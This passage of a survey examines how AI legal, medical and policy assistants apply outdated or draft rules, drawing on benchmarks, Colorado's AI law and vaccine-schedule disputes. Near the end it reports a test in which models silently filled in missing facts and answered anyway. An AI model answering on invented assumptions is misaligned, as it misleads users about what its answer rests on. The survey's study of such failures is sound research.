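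The German study gives more reason for doubt. The date filter had removed every version not in force at the relevant time, so the models should have received only law from the right period. But on older questions about one provision, DeepSeek v3.2 earned full marks for applying the right version in only 48% of answers, ChatGPT-5.2 in 56%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 73%. The search may have missed the decisive section, or the models may have received it and relied on memory anyway. Prior and colleagues do not separate these causes. A clearer test would give models the old text of a famous rule that has since changed and count how often they answer with the new rule.

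### Commercial research tools

Law firms mostly use commercial products that search a vendor's own database. The best-known independent test of these products is the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) summarises the study as finding that leading tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time despite retrieval. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because the study defined hallucination broadly and the products have since changed.

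de Martim argues that retrieval has changed the kind of error that legal AI makes. Models without documents invented citations, while models with documents tend to cite real texts that are out of date or incomplete. This is plausible, but neither of the newer product tests described here counts version errors separately.

One test has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58% right and the one from Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to build, got 83%. Afane and colleagues raised that score to 92% after finding that the answer key, prepared by government lawyers, had missed many provisions, but they did not fully re-mark the commercial tools. Most of the errors they describe in the commercial tools are confusions between related rules, such as reading a law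 on child support deductions as one on food stamp debts, and a collection of laws labelled by date would not fix those.

The other test had more favourable results. For Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 questions on US law from ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four were about 80% accurate and scored higher overall than a group of practising lawyers working without AI. The legal products generally cited better sources, except on questions that needed the latest information, where ChatGPT did better because it searched the open web.

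One of those questions was how many states require a uniform application form for hospital financial assistance. The answer key, dated March 2025, listed three and noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. Vals collected the answers in the first three weeks of July. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado or the repeal. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in effect, but cited only an article on the subject.

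The marking scheme also makes version errors hard to see. An answer that cited a draft bill or a superseded law instead of the adopted text could still get two of the three points for its sources. The results may not represent the market, because vendors could withdraw before publication and the companies that had entered the legal research part of an earlier study declined to take part in this one.

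Buyers of legal AI have little evidence to judge it by. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the published tests and finds that they appear slowly, measure different tasks and cover a fast-changing field. It also points out that newer models are not always more reliable than older ones.

### What dated collections leave open

None of the retrieval experiments was designed to test whether a model mistakes a draft for law. A collection that holds only enacted versions keeps drafts out, as long as the program searches nothing else. The Chinese agent also searched the web, where it could find a bill as easily as a statute. A date filter alone doesn't keep drafts out. If someone adds a proposal to the collection with its publication date as the start date, the filter will treat it as law from that day.

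Leaving drafts out altogether can also omit information that users need. A company that asked about its hiring tool in June 2026 needed to know about the agreed delay, which a collection of enacted law could not have included. It would be better to include drafts and label them clearly. Gracia's experiment with labelled corrections suggests that models can use such information, though nobody has tested this with drafts. Even enacted text can need a label. The French database marks some versions as "stillborn", apparently because another law changed them before they took effect, and Cymbler and colleagues kept these out of their search index.

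Missing dates are a more common problem. The German and French questions all included a date, and Fan and colleagues added the year to some of their test questions themselves. Real users often leave the date out, and the program then has nothing to filter by unless it asks for a date or assumes today's.

Other questions contain more than one date. In the case of the debt guaranteed in 2016 and disputed in court in 2023, a pattern match would find both years but couldn't determine which one to use, because that depends on the rules for the transition from the old law to the new one. A filter that uses the wrong date will return the wrong version of the law, even though the text is accurate.

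Some places also lack an official history of their laws. Prior and colleagues took their German texts from buzer.de, a private website, because they found no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions. Cymbler and colleagues, however, list the German government's own site among the official sources with dated versions. Prior and colleagues are probably right, since they needed an official source for their own work and settled for an unofficial one. De Martim says that Brazil's compilations, which show a law as amended up to a given date, are also unofficial.

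Gaps in a version history make answers less precise. Stuhlmann and colleagues deleted about three quarters of the versions in their software collection and asked the system again when certain features had changed. It named the exact version in 20% of answers, down from 82%. In 85% of cases, though, it still named the correct pair of remaining versions on either side of the change. For a lawyer, an answer like "between 2015 and 2021" may be accurate but useless if the events in the case took place in 2018.

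A history of statutes also leaves out rules that exist only in regulations or agency policy. Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for instance, let some unemployed people look only for part-time work, but Afane and colleagues found that this rule is not in their statutes. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed the rule in all three states.

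## Consequences for compliance, tax and court work

A version error causes harm only when someone acts on it, and that person may follow a nonexistent requirement or overlook a real one. Colorado's AI law illustrates both mistakes, because the state delayed it and then replaced it before companies had to comply.

### Four start dates in Colorado

An employer in Denver that uses software to rank job applicants might ask a model when it must comply with Colorado's AI law. Official documents contain four dates.

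| Start date | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | The 2024 Act as signed | Law until 25 November 2025 |
| 30 June 2026 | A 2025 amendment | Law from 25 November 2025 to 14 May 2026 |
| 1 August 2027 | A 2025 House bill | Never law |
| 1 January 2027 | The 2026 Act | Current law |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) regulated AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, and set its main duties to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 with *Senate Bill 25B-004*. Governor Jared Polis signed the delay on 28 August, but it took effect only on 25 November, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). For three months, the later date had been enacted but the law in force still gave the earlier one. The legislature also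 received a bill to postpone the duties to August 2027 but did not pass it.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 Act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Polis signed a new Act that repealed and replaced the old provisions. Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 Act "will not take effect". It had formally been in force since May 2024, but its duties on companies never applied.

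The Colorado General Assembly's official record of the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), states that the law takes effect on 14 May 2026 and its duties start on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says only that the law goes into effect on 1 January. Davis Polk adds the condition that the attorney general must first finish the detailed rules, but the legislature's summary only requires the attorney general to adopt them by that date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

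Those detailed rules were still in draft when the state held a public hearing on them on 26 October. A good answer to the employer in late 2026 therefore has to cover both the statute and the rules, and make clear that the statute has been enacted but the rules are unfinished.

### What each mistake costs

The 2026 Act is narrower than the one it replaced. The table compares some of the duties of a company that uses such a system.

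| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Complete impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notify people that the system is involved in a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | Yes, on request |

An employer who relied on the 2024 text in early June 2026 would have hurried to finish an impact assessment that the law no longer required. A web search might have reinforced the mistake. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared on 8 June, 25 days after the repeal, and still described the old deadline as 22 days away.

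Needless compliance work can be expensive. For the EU's AI Act, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. Colorado's assessments are different, so these figures are only a rough guide. Preparing early was less wasteful in the EU than in Colorado, which dropped the duty altogether. The EU only delayed its duty, so companies that had prepared will still need most of that work in 2027 or 2028.

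If a model treated the unsuccessful House bill as law, the employer would make the opposite mistake, planning for August 2027 and starting seven months late. An employer could also read that Colorado has repealed its AI Act, which is true, and wrongly conclude that it has no duties.

In both cases, the people harmed most may never have used the model. From January, a rejected applicant should receive a plain-language description of the software's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. If an employer doesn't know about these duties, applicants may never learn that software was involved.

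The employer's own legal risk is smaller at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before taking action. The attorney general's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise does not bind the office later. An employer misled by a model would probably get a chance to correct the mistake, but could not count on leniency.

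Following the stricter 2024 Act would not fully protect the employer here, because that Act does not cover everything the 2026 Act requires. For example, the official summary of the 2024 Act mentions no 30-day deadline, so an employer could complete every assessment in the old law and still send its explanations too late.

### A test fixed to the law of 1 May

In 2026 the German company regenold tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the EU's AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes the test's 110 open questions. For each one, an expert listed the points a correct answer must contain and the articles it should cite. The company invited about 50 organisations to enter an assistant built for the purpose, and five did.

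The researchers compared these five with three general systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five excerpts retrieved from the Act, and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search. In the easy mode, each system answered a single question. In the hard mode, the question followed a long conversation, and a simulated user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again. GPT-5.4 judged the answers.

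| System | All points correct, easy mode | All points correct, hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% |

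Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems in both modes on the overall score, which combines eight measures, including brevity and speed. On correctness alone, GPT-5.5 with excerpts matched them in the easy mode and did slightly better in the hard one. The two specialists scored higher overall mainly because their answers were shorter and their references more precise. Tone did not indicate quality, because the judge found at least 94% of every system's answers professional and clear.

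The answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July, and testing continued until about mid-August. An assistant that used the current law in August could therefore have given a correct answer that contradicted the key.

One example of how this could happen is the question of whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment moved that cutoff to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, so the question is now out of date. It was among the ten questions that systems most often got wrong, and they failed it in 36 of 48 judgements.

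The amendment is not the documented cause of these failures, though. The point that the tested systems missed was which older systems must comply anyway, and the one answer quoted from Pharos Labs failed because it left out the EU's large-scale IT systems. Virgolin and colleagues do not report any up-to-date answer that the judge marked wrong, or say when each system was tested. They acknowledge that the amendment is outside the benchmark's scope.

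The judge could not detect the problem because it was instructed to apply the listed points and never question them. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgements in a sample, which is good evidence that the judge applied the answer key properly but doesn't show whether the key was current.

The opposite effect is more certain, because an assistant with no information about the amendment could earn full marks in August, when some of its answers would already have misled a real company. A buyer who sees a score of 90% learns that the assistant handles the original Act well, but not whether the vendor keeps the assistant up to date.

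### Compliance checkers built on drafts

Many companies use a *compliance checker* instead of asking a chatbot. This is usually an online questionnaire that sorts an AI system into one of the EU AI Act's risk categories and lists the duties for that category. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and studied 12 of them closely.

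One condition for selection was that a checker used the text in the Official Journal rather than an early draft. The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, more than a year after the final text came out, so this condition suggests that draft-based checkers were still a practical concern. But the study excluded draft-based checkers, so it provides no evidence of how often they give wrong advice or what their users did with it.

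Only two of the 12 selected checkers use AI. The others follow rules that their developers wrote, so a version error in them would come from a developer who didn't update the rules, not from a model's training. Such an error could reach many people, since one of the checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, two months before the amendment. Tao and colleagues did not test whether the checkers kept up with changes in the law, but they recommend that developers keep a versioned store of legal rules, each linked to its source.

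The study also examined 48 reports that eight of the questionnaires produced for six invented AI systems. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is reasonable, since how the law applies depends on facts that a questionnaire may not have collected. But the reports often didn't make clear whether a hedge reflected missing facts or a condition in the law itself. A reader also cannot tell from a general "may apply" that the legislature has changed the rule.

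One of the two AI-based checkers had a different weakness. Given the same description of a system, it wrongly classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The mistake probably came from faulty reasoning rather than an outdated rule, but the effect would have been much the same, since the company might have abandoned a product that the law allows.

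### Tax bills, city advice and court filings

In tax, the cost of both kinds of mistake is easy to calculate. France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and is 25% today. If a model applied today's rate to 2018 profit, a company would underpay by €8,333 on every €100,000 taxed at the standard rate, and might later owe interest or a penalty as well. If the model applied the 2018 standard rate to current profit, the company would overpay by the same amount and would have to notice the mistake to get its money back.

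Advice from governments can contain similar errors, but the cause is often hard to establish. In March 2024, the news site The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had launched for business owners. The chatbot said shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020. That answer would have been right a few years earlier, so it may have come from an outdated version of the law. But the chatbot also said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, an error unrelated to any recent change, so it may simply have been unreliable.

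In court, it is hard to separate the harm done by outdated law from the harm done by invented cases. The two filings in Charlotin's sample that cited repealed law and the outdated policy cited in British Columbia all involved other faults, so they do not show what a party loses when an outdated rule is the only problem.

Two decisions on other kinds of AI mistake indicate who would be responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and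 noted that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

Neither decision concerned a superseded rule, but the reasoning in both seems to apply to one, because citing a repealed statute as current law makes a filing inaccurate just as citing an invented case does.

A company that relies on a checker or chatbot for its own compliance is in a weaker position than the airline's passenger. Tao and colleagues observe that checkers often present their results as information only and recommend professional review, which leaves liability with the user. They found disclaimers for six of the eight questionnaires. A small business that chose a free checker because it couldn't afford a lawyer may therefore bear the whole loss.

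### People and official pages also go out of date

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that human advisers and official guidance make version errors too. Colorado alone provides several examples.

- In April 2026, the legislature's page on the 2024 Act still gave 1 February 2026 as the start date, months after the delay took effect. A note explains that the summary describes the bill as enacted, but a hurried reader could miss it.
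- The Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act* combines the final text of the 2025 delay with a summary of the bill as introduced. The introduced bill would have replaced the 2024 Act with a different set of duties, while the final one changed little more than the dates.
- Digital Policy Alert's *Act concerning measures to increase transparency for Artificial Intelligence systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists the abandoned duties as law from 30 June 2026. This is a draft taken as law, and the outdated summary may well be where it came from.
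- The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) gives the 2024 Act the wrong bill number, SB 24-204 instead of SB 24-205. The attorney general's web page calls the 2024 Act by the name of the 2026 Act.

Researchers can also miss changes to the law. The study of compliance checkers gives 2 August 2026 in its background section as the start of most of the AI Act's remaining duties, without mentioning that the high-risk duties now start later.

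Experts also disagree about what a rule requires even when they read the same text. Marino and colleagues had three people with legal training rate each of 120 descriptions of AI systems for compliance with an article of the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Given the same article, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all but seven descriptions within one point of the experts' median.

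That is a good result for the model, but it doesn't show whether people or models make more version errors, because the researchers supplied the article and neither the experts nor the models had to choose a version. Version errors were also not counted separately in the Vals comparison, in which AI tools outscored practising lawyers on legal research. A fair test would give lawyers and models the same undated questions shortly after a change in the law, with the same access to sources.

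A model's error can be harder for a reader to catch than a person's, even if both err equally often. The Tech Times article has its date, 8 June 2026, at the top, so a reader who has heard about the repeal can see which came first. A model that repeats the article's claim may leave out the date. Models can also repeat human mistakes, such as the tracker's entry, that they pick up from training text and search results.

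## Medical guidelines and organisations' own policies

A medical guideline is advice from a professional society, a health agency or an international body on how to treat a condition. Guidelines rarely stop applying to everyone on a known date, the way Colorado's 2024 AI Act did when the state repealed it. Two bodies can give conflicting advice on the same condition, and neither can repeal the other's. A hospital may keep using an old edition after a new one appears. Old editions also matter for judging past care, since a doctor in 2018 could only follow the advice available then.

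Companies have someone who can approve a policy, but usually no official gazette. The approved travel policy, a draft for next year and a copy from three years ago may all be in the same shared folder, and the newest file may be the draft.

"In force" therefore fits these rules poorly. It is more useful to ask which version is *current*, and the answer depends on the setting.

| Setting | Current version | What an answer should name |
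|---|---|---|
| Medical guideline | The latest final edition from a particular body, unless that body has withdrawn it | The body and the year |
| Official advice under legal challenge | The latest advice that no court has suspended | The agency, the court order and their dates |
| Company policy | The latest approved version whose start date has passed | The start date and the staff or customers it covers |

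By these definitions, a guideline that a society has published only for comment is still a draft.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question. Its reviewers update many of them as new evidence appears. In 2011, for example, they called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

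Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a test from these reviews. They collected the abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini write a question from each review's objectives and classify the verdict in its conclusions as supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Reviewers had examined 1,535 topics more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512. Those 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and two annotators, one a physician, checked all its verdicts by hand.

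Eight models answered closed-book. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both wrong and missed verdicts. The middle columns show how well closed-book answers match the old verdicts and the latest ones.

| Model | Full set | Changed questions, old verdicts | Changed questions, latest verdicts | Answers that gave the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
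| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |

Vladika and colleagues found that every model scored higher on the full set of questions than on the latest verdicts for questions whose verdicts had changed. They did not score unchanged verdicts separately, but the full set is the nearest substitute because changed questions are a small part of it.

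The researchers conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but their figures support a weaker claim. With three possible verdicts, a model that guessed at random would give the old one a third of the time, and these models gave it in 32–41% of answers. Six models matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones, Mistral by only 0.2 points, while Llama and OLMo matched the latest ones better. A tendency to answer "supported" also makes a model look more up to date, since a model that always gave that answer would match 43% of the latest verdicts and 30% of the old ones. The test shows most clearly that the models did badly on these questions whichever verdict counted as correct.

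Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings have had more time to spread across the web and into training text. They have some direct evidence, which the studies of Chinese and Vietnamese law lacked. In OLMo 2's training text, which is public, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. Average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and a 2023 training cutoff can't explain a decline that began so early. But OLMo 2 is one of the two models that fitted the latest verdicts better, so the title counts don't explain its own answers well.

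Adding the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points. None scored above 43, perhaps because the first result is often not the latest review.

### Before and after a guideline revision

In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guidelines on chronic hepatitis B. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 that began days later. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the two editions recommend different treatment, and seven physicians rated GPT-4's advice. Without the new text, its advice agreed with the 2024 edition 51% of the time. When the researchers provided the text, agreement rose to 91%. Relying on the old edition would have directly changed how these patients were treated. But the test covered only five cases and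 used an old model that could not have learned the new edition in training.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used many more guidelines in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of old and new editions by the same body. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 55% and 25%.

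The models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its level for current advice when a question asked for the advice in the older edition. This resembles the results for Chinese courts, where models applied the current code to old cases. In medicine, this error could lead a reviewer to fault a doctor for not following advice that was issued after the treatment.

Guan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 whether an old and a new recommendation each agreed with the latest guideline in every year from 2000 to 2026. The model switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year in fewer than 4% of cases. This standard is strict because each case required 54 answers, but GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern in 78% of cases.

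Search tools helped only somewhat. GPT-5's accuracy on current advice rose from 80% to 85% with one set of tools but fell to 77% with another. In one case, the system found both the right guideline and web pages that conflicted with it, and answered wrongly.

Models face obstacles other than conflicting pages. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave the models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and applied the change in full.

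| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Qwen3-4B did not fully apply the guideline change in about 41% of its answers, but only 6% of its answers kept outdated advice. More often, the model left out a detail, such as a condition on who should get the treatment, or misstated how strongly the guideline recommends it. Outdated advice appeared most often, in 11% of answers, when the revision had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3% when the revision had added a new recommendation.

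Incomplete answers can still harm patients. Two clinicians assessed 300 answers, found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong. Zeng and colleagues did not draw this sample purely at random, so the proportions don't apply to answers in general. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of its answers with outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely affected the share that fully applied the change.

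Public chatbots also change between tests. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares their answers to the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some changes moved the advice closer to the guidelines and others further from them. By the second test, only some of the chatbots reflected guidelines from 2023. A hospital that tested a chatbot last year therefore can't assume the results still hold.

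*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* mentions a model that relied on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death, which no longer matched the American Academy of Neurology's guidance. This example illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how often models make it.

### When official advice is itself in dispute

Suppose a parent asks in December 2026 which vaccines the US government recommends for children. Early that year, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, CBS News reported. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) kept its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases, according to AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026). The American Medical Association and other professional organisations endorsed the AAP's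 schedule, according to Berg's *Pediatric vaccines* (2026).

The AAP and other groups sued. In March a federal court issued a preliminary injunction blocking the changes to the schedule while the case continues, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The judge also blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees from serving on the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. On 6 October an appeals court heard the government's challenge to the order on the appointments, which a government lawyer said was keeping the committee from meeting (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

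A model whose training text ends in February 2026 would have good reason to give the reduced schedule as current. A model that looks for the newest document could instead mistake an executive order or a request for public comment for a new schedule, much as it might mistake a bill for law. On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that sought to separate the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and to use a new task force for federal recommendations. KFF judged in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that the order was unlikely to have immediate or sweeping effects, partly because courts had blocked similar actions. Two weeks later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public whether it should change the categories of vaccine recommendation.

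An accurate answer to the parent would have to include several facts:

- The CDC reduced its schedule in 2026, and a court suspended the reduction in March.
- The government has appealed, so the answer needs the date of the latest ruling the model knows of.
- The AAP recommends a broader schedule, which other medical organisations support.
- The parent's state may follow neither version exactly. KFF notes that states are increasingly separating their policies from federal advice.

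The answer should also give the category of each recommendation. HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) explains that the default for a routine recommendation is to vaccinate, while "shared clinical decision-making" has no default and leaves the choice to the doctor and family. Neither category is advice against a vaccine. Giving only the numbers would also be misleading, because the 17 and 11 refer to immunisations and the AAP's 18 to diseases.

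The dispute can also keep old advice current for longer. In September, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the CDC's decisions on vaccines had stalled. An old date on a federal vaccine page therefore doesn't prove that newer advice exists.

### Finding the approved version of a company policy

Company policies are rarely in a model's training text, so an employee who asks a workplace assistant about parental leave relies on the assistant's search. Researchers have tested such searches mostly on invented documents, because companies seldom publish their policies.

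For *LayerRAG-Bench*, Shams (2026) created 80 company policies, each with a current and a superseded document, and three questions per policy. A search that checked each document's status and year ranked the right document first for 90% of the questions. Without that check, it did so for 48%, about what choosing between the two versions at random would give.

Shams then tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the search index lacked the current policy, no answer could be correct, but the models rarely gave the old policy as the answer. Only 24 of 4,320 answers relied on a retrieved document and were wrong. When the search returned text from the wrong user session, 78% of answers relied on that text and were wrong, for instance giving a limit of 30 days when the correct limit was 45. The models may have responded to labels marking the old policies as superseded, while nothing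 marked the other text as unsuitable. If so, an unlabelled old policy in a real company would be much more dangerous than these results suggest. The tests were one independent researcher's work and used artificial documents that were tidier than real folders.

Two other tests include problems that a search by date alone would miss or make worse. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) has questions for which one document supersedes another, and it checks for answers that report only the outdated information. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 60 policy topics with four versions each. Some topics also include a more recent message on Slack, a workplace chat service, that contradicts the official policy, but the policy is still the correct answer. An unapproved draft that is newer than the policy poses much the same problem.

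Policies can also differ by country, product or type of employee. Stuhlmann and colleagues built a version-aware system for software manuals and British statutes, but it tracks only differences between versions. They point out that adding another filter, such as country, is easy, but recording every change across both versions and countries is much harder.

LinkedIn hides old versions of its help pages from its customer support assistant. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) explains that each update creates a new snapshot of the help content, and that the company keeps the older snapshots but the assistant searches only the latest one. This should work well for questions about current rules, as long as staff update the pages when a policy changes. Otherwise, the latest snapshot will still contain the old policy. An assistant that can search only the latest snapshot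 also can't tell a customer which terms applied to a purchase last year.

Evidence of such failures in real workplaces is anecdotal. The clearest case comes from Amazon, which reviewed several outages of its shopping site in March 2026. Amazon says that in one of them an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It says AI-written code caused none of the outages, and it blames its own systems for letting a user error spread so widely. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw an internal document that initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the review meeting.

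An engineering wiki is not quite a policy, and one incident can't show how often workplace assistants rely on old documents. Evidence from customer service is weaker still, because neither the Air Canada case nor the New York City case established that an old policy caused the chatbot's wrong answers. To find out, an investigator would need to know which documents the chatbot retrieved and which version the organisation had approved at the time.

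## When a model should warn that a rule may have changed

Better search and tidier policy folders won't remove every doubt about which version of a rule is current. A model can still give a useful answer if it makes clear what it is unsure of. Suppose a company asks when its stand-alone hiring tool must comply with the EU's AI Act. The model could be unsure of four things:

- *The wording.* The model doesn't remember whether the Act gives 2 August or 2 September 2026. Reading the text would settle this.
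- *The legal status.* The model remembers a text with the date 2 December 2027, but not whether it was a proposal or a law. The official record of the procedure would settle this.
- *Changes since the training cutoff.* The model knows the law of March 2026, but nothing later. This takes a search for amendments.
- *The date that governs the case.* The model knows every version, but not when the relevant events took place. Often only the user can supply that date.

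The right answer can depend on when the events happened. In one of the German test questions from Prior and colleagues, a careless auditor approved a company's faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company lost €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap for such a company is now €1.5 million. If the company leaves out the date of the audit, the model should ask for it. Models often don't, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a test in which they silently filled in missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

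A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of an answer is in doubt. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a rule's wording, 99% sure of its status, 74% sure that nothing has changed and 98% sure of the date. If these doubts are independent, the model is about 68% sure of its answer. A model that is 70% sure of the wording and 99% sure of each of the other three is also about 68% sure. The first model's user should look for amendments and the second's should read the article, but neither user can learn this from the 68% figure alone.

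Showing more uncertainty scores may not help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw none of these. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy. The scores covered parts of an answer rather than kinds of doubt, but the result is still a reason for a model to state its doubt in words and name the check that would resolve it.

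### Estimating the chance of a change

A model can estimate the chance of a change since its cutoff without any documents. If a rule changes on average *r* times a year, and a change is equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

The chance that a rule has not changed since the cutoff is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of changes per year and *t* is the number of years since the cutoff. If a rule changes once every five years on average, *r* is 0.2. Eighteen months after the cutoff, *t* is 1.5, *rt* is 0.3, and the chance that the rule has changed is about 26%. The rate *r* should count only changes that would alter the answer, since many amendments affect only the wording.

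A model should assume that some kinds of rules go out of date faster than others. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example from a cancer patient's records. A search that aged all facts at the same rate ranked 100-day-old blood pressure readings above a genetic mutation that was still present. When each kind of fact had its own rate, the mutation rose to second place and the readings fell to last. In law, using a single rate would similarly produce too many warnings about old definitions and too few about tax rates.

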